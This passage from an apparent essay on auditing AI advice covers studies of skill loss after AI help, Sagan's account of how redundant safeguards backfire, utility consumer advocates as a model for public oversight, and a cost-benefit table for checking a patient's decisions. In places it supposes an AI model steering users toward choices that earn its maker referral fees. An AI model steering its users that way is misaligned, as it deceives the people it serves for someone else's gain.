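Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found that people did worse on their own after less than 15 minutes of AI help. In their second experiment, which had 585 people in the final analysis, some had help from GPT-5 with a set of fraction problems and others worked alone. On three further problems without AI, those who had been given GPT-5 solved 71%, compared with 77% for the others. Within the GPT-5 group, people who had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had mainly asked for hints solved 76%. People chose how to use the AI, so differences between them may explain part of that gap. Their pay didn't depend on right answers, so some may have stopped trying.

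Convenience probably makes this worse. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes a logic-puzzle experiment in which people asked for more help when it cost them less, and those who asked for help did worse once help was no longer available.

There is also evidence that using older tools doesn't erode skill. Margondai and colleagues cite reviews of 79 and 54 classroom studies in which calculators improved students' mathematical skills. They also cite research on pilots, in which automation left manual skills largely intact but weakened pilots' ability to keep track of the situation, diagnose failures and decide what to do next. The pilots' problem seems closer to the patient's, because a principal needs much the same abilities to notice that her adviser has gone wrong.

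None of these experiments tested whether people got worse at catching an AI's errors. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) followed people over three rounds of questions and asked how confident they felt about checking AI answers, but confidence is weak evidence of how well they could do it.

Practice without AI can also mean that doctors find fewer polyps. If the less experienced Norwegian doctors did one procedure in ten unaided, they would find a polyp of that size in about 8 fewer patients per 1,000, judging by their results before they had AI and with it. The experienced doctors would find just as many, since the AI didn't help them. Nobody has shown that one procedure in ten is enough to keep a skill.

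### How an extra safeguard can make things worse

Officials responded to the attacks of September 2001 by adding guards at nuclear plants. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Scott Sagan (2004) described three ways in which these additional checks could make the plants less secure.

One risk of adding a check is common failure, in which the added part brings down the system it was meant to protect. For example, each new guard is another person who might be working for the attackers. Likewise, each adviser who gets the patient's records is another person who could leak them or take money from a clinic.

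Another problem is shirking, in which each reviewer leaves the work to the others. Suppose one reviewer catches 70% of the assistant's errors. Two who each work as hard as that one, and whose misses are independent, would catch 91%. But if each relies on the other and catches only 45%, together they catch slightly less than 70%, and the patient pays for two reviews.

Overcompensation occurs when people take more risks because they feel safer. Suppose a second opinion cuts a patient's chance of a harmful mistake from 2% to 1% per decision. If she feels so reassured that she hands over 30 decisions a year instead of 10, she can expect 0.3 harmful mistakes a year instead of 0.2.

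In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan tested Sagan's three mechanisms in a simplified computer simulation of a security system. The results supported two of them, including common failure. A simulation can show that a mechanism is possible, but not how often it occurs in practice.

In *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, Carroll (2004) replied to Sagan by distinguishing how people design a system from how others operate it. His example was the two American fighter pilots who shot down two American helicopters over Iraq in 1994. The procedure required both pilots to identify the helicopters independently. The second pilot didn't get a clear view and reported only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot assumed the other had identified them correctly.

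The harm depends on how the check is designed, and the design has to allow for how people behave. If the second pilot had had to name the type of helicopter before hearing the first pilot's answer, his uncertainty would have been obvious. The patient can ask each surgeon, without mentioning any other reviewer, to write down what he examined and concluded. An auditor can slip a few recommendations with known errors into each reviewer's work to see who is still paying attention. These precautions deal with shirking better than with overcompensation, which is up to the patient herself.

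### Who could pay for the checks

The person who most needs an independent check is usually badly placed to pay for it. A patient who recognises steering 10% of the time would need about 500 hours to audit the assistant herself, while a service whose experts recognise it 90% of the time would need 55 hours. At £100 an hour, the service's audit would cost £5,500, or 55p for each of 10,000 members. Sharing an audit works only if the assistant steers all the members in the same way, because an audit of the common version can miss how it steers one person.

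Such a service also has trouble collecting the 55p. If the audit makes the maker behave, everyone benefits equally whether or not they paid, so too few people may join. A public body can avoid this problem by charging everyone.

American states already do something similar for electricity and other utilities. A state commission decides what a utility may charge, and the utility knows far more about its costs than the commission does. As prices rose in the 1970s, states began to set up *consumer advocates*, offices that argue for customers before the commission. *Public Utilities Commissions and Consumer Advocates* (Duncan, Eagles and Suetake, 2026) counts these offices in 44 states and the District of Columbia. Their median budget is $2.0 million a year, and the money comes from state budgets, fees on utility bills and other sources.

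Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013), in *The impact of consumer advocates on regulatory policy*, explain that consumer advocates are effective because they have a right to see everything the utility files in a rate case, and can hire their own experts and appeal to the courts. The commission can't simply ignore them, because it must base its decision on the evidence. In 2006, for example, the Illinois utility Commonwealth Edison asked for a return of 11.0% on its shareholders' investment. A consumer group's expert used a different method to argue for much less. The commission allowed 10.045%, slightly below what its own staff had recommended.

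Across 1,349 rate reviews between 1980 and 2007, commissions in states with an advocate allowed utilities returns that were 0.45 percentage points lower on average. The difference came to $7.9 million for an average utility, several times the budget of a typical advocate's office. Utilities in those states also asked for rate increases less often, possibly because they expected a challenge and controlled their costs better. States chose whether to have an advocate, so some of the difference may have other causes, even though Fremeth and colleagues tried to correct for this statistically. Most of the $7.9 million is a transfer from shareholders to customers, not a net gain to society.

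Consumer advocates have roughly a tenth of the commissions' staff and budget, and Duncan and colleagues report that chronic underfunding keeps them out of some cases. Legal scholars have objected that outside participation delays decisions, makes them more expensive and can distract the agency from more important issues. Advocates also represent customers as a group, even though different customers' interests may conflict. Fremeth and colleagues found that in places with an advocate, households paid less relative to businesses.

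A public advocate for users of AI assistants could demand the contracts that contain referral fees, which neither the patient nor a private service could do. It could also seek fines that don't depend on anyone cancelling a subscription. But governors or other politicians appoint most heads of the utility offices, so the makers of AI systems would have a new person to try to influence. The advocate would also know nothing about this patient's back, so she would still have to pay for her own surgeon, with at most a subsidy from a public body.

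### Which decisions are worth checking

A check is worthwhile if the harm it is expected to prevent exceeds its total burden on the patient. The expected harm prevented is the chance that the advice is wrong, times the chance that the check reveals the error in time, times the harm she could still avoid. Suppose the assistant is wrong 10% of the time about each of the decisions below.

| Decision | Harm she could still avoid | Chance that a check reveals an error | Expected harm avoided | Cost of the check |
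|---|---|---|---|---|
| Have the operation | £20,000 | 50% | £1,000 | £550 |
| Try a new exercise for a week | £100 | 50% | £5 | £30 |
| Give up her job to protect her back | £20,000 | 5% | £100 | £550 |

She should check the advice about the operation, because the stakes are high, she can't undo it, and another surgeon has a good chance of spotting a mistake. The check would still be worthwhile if it sometimes led her to reject good advice, as long as those mistakes added less than £450 to its expected cost. She doesn't need to check the advice about the exercise in advance, since she can stop if it hurts. For decisions like this, an occasional random check or a shared audit makes more sense.

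In practice she should check more often where the maker earns a fee, if she knows about the fee.

Her job matters as much as the operation, but a check on that decision adds little because no expert can confidently tell her whether she will regret leaving. She could make the decision easier to reverse by asking for six months' leave instead of resigning. She could also decide without consulting the assistant, which involves no fees and gives it no chance to influence her.
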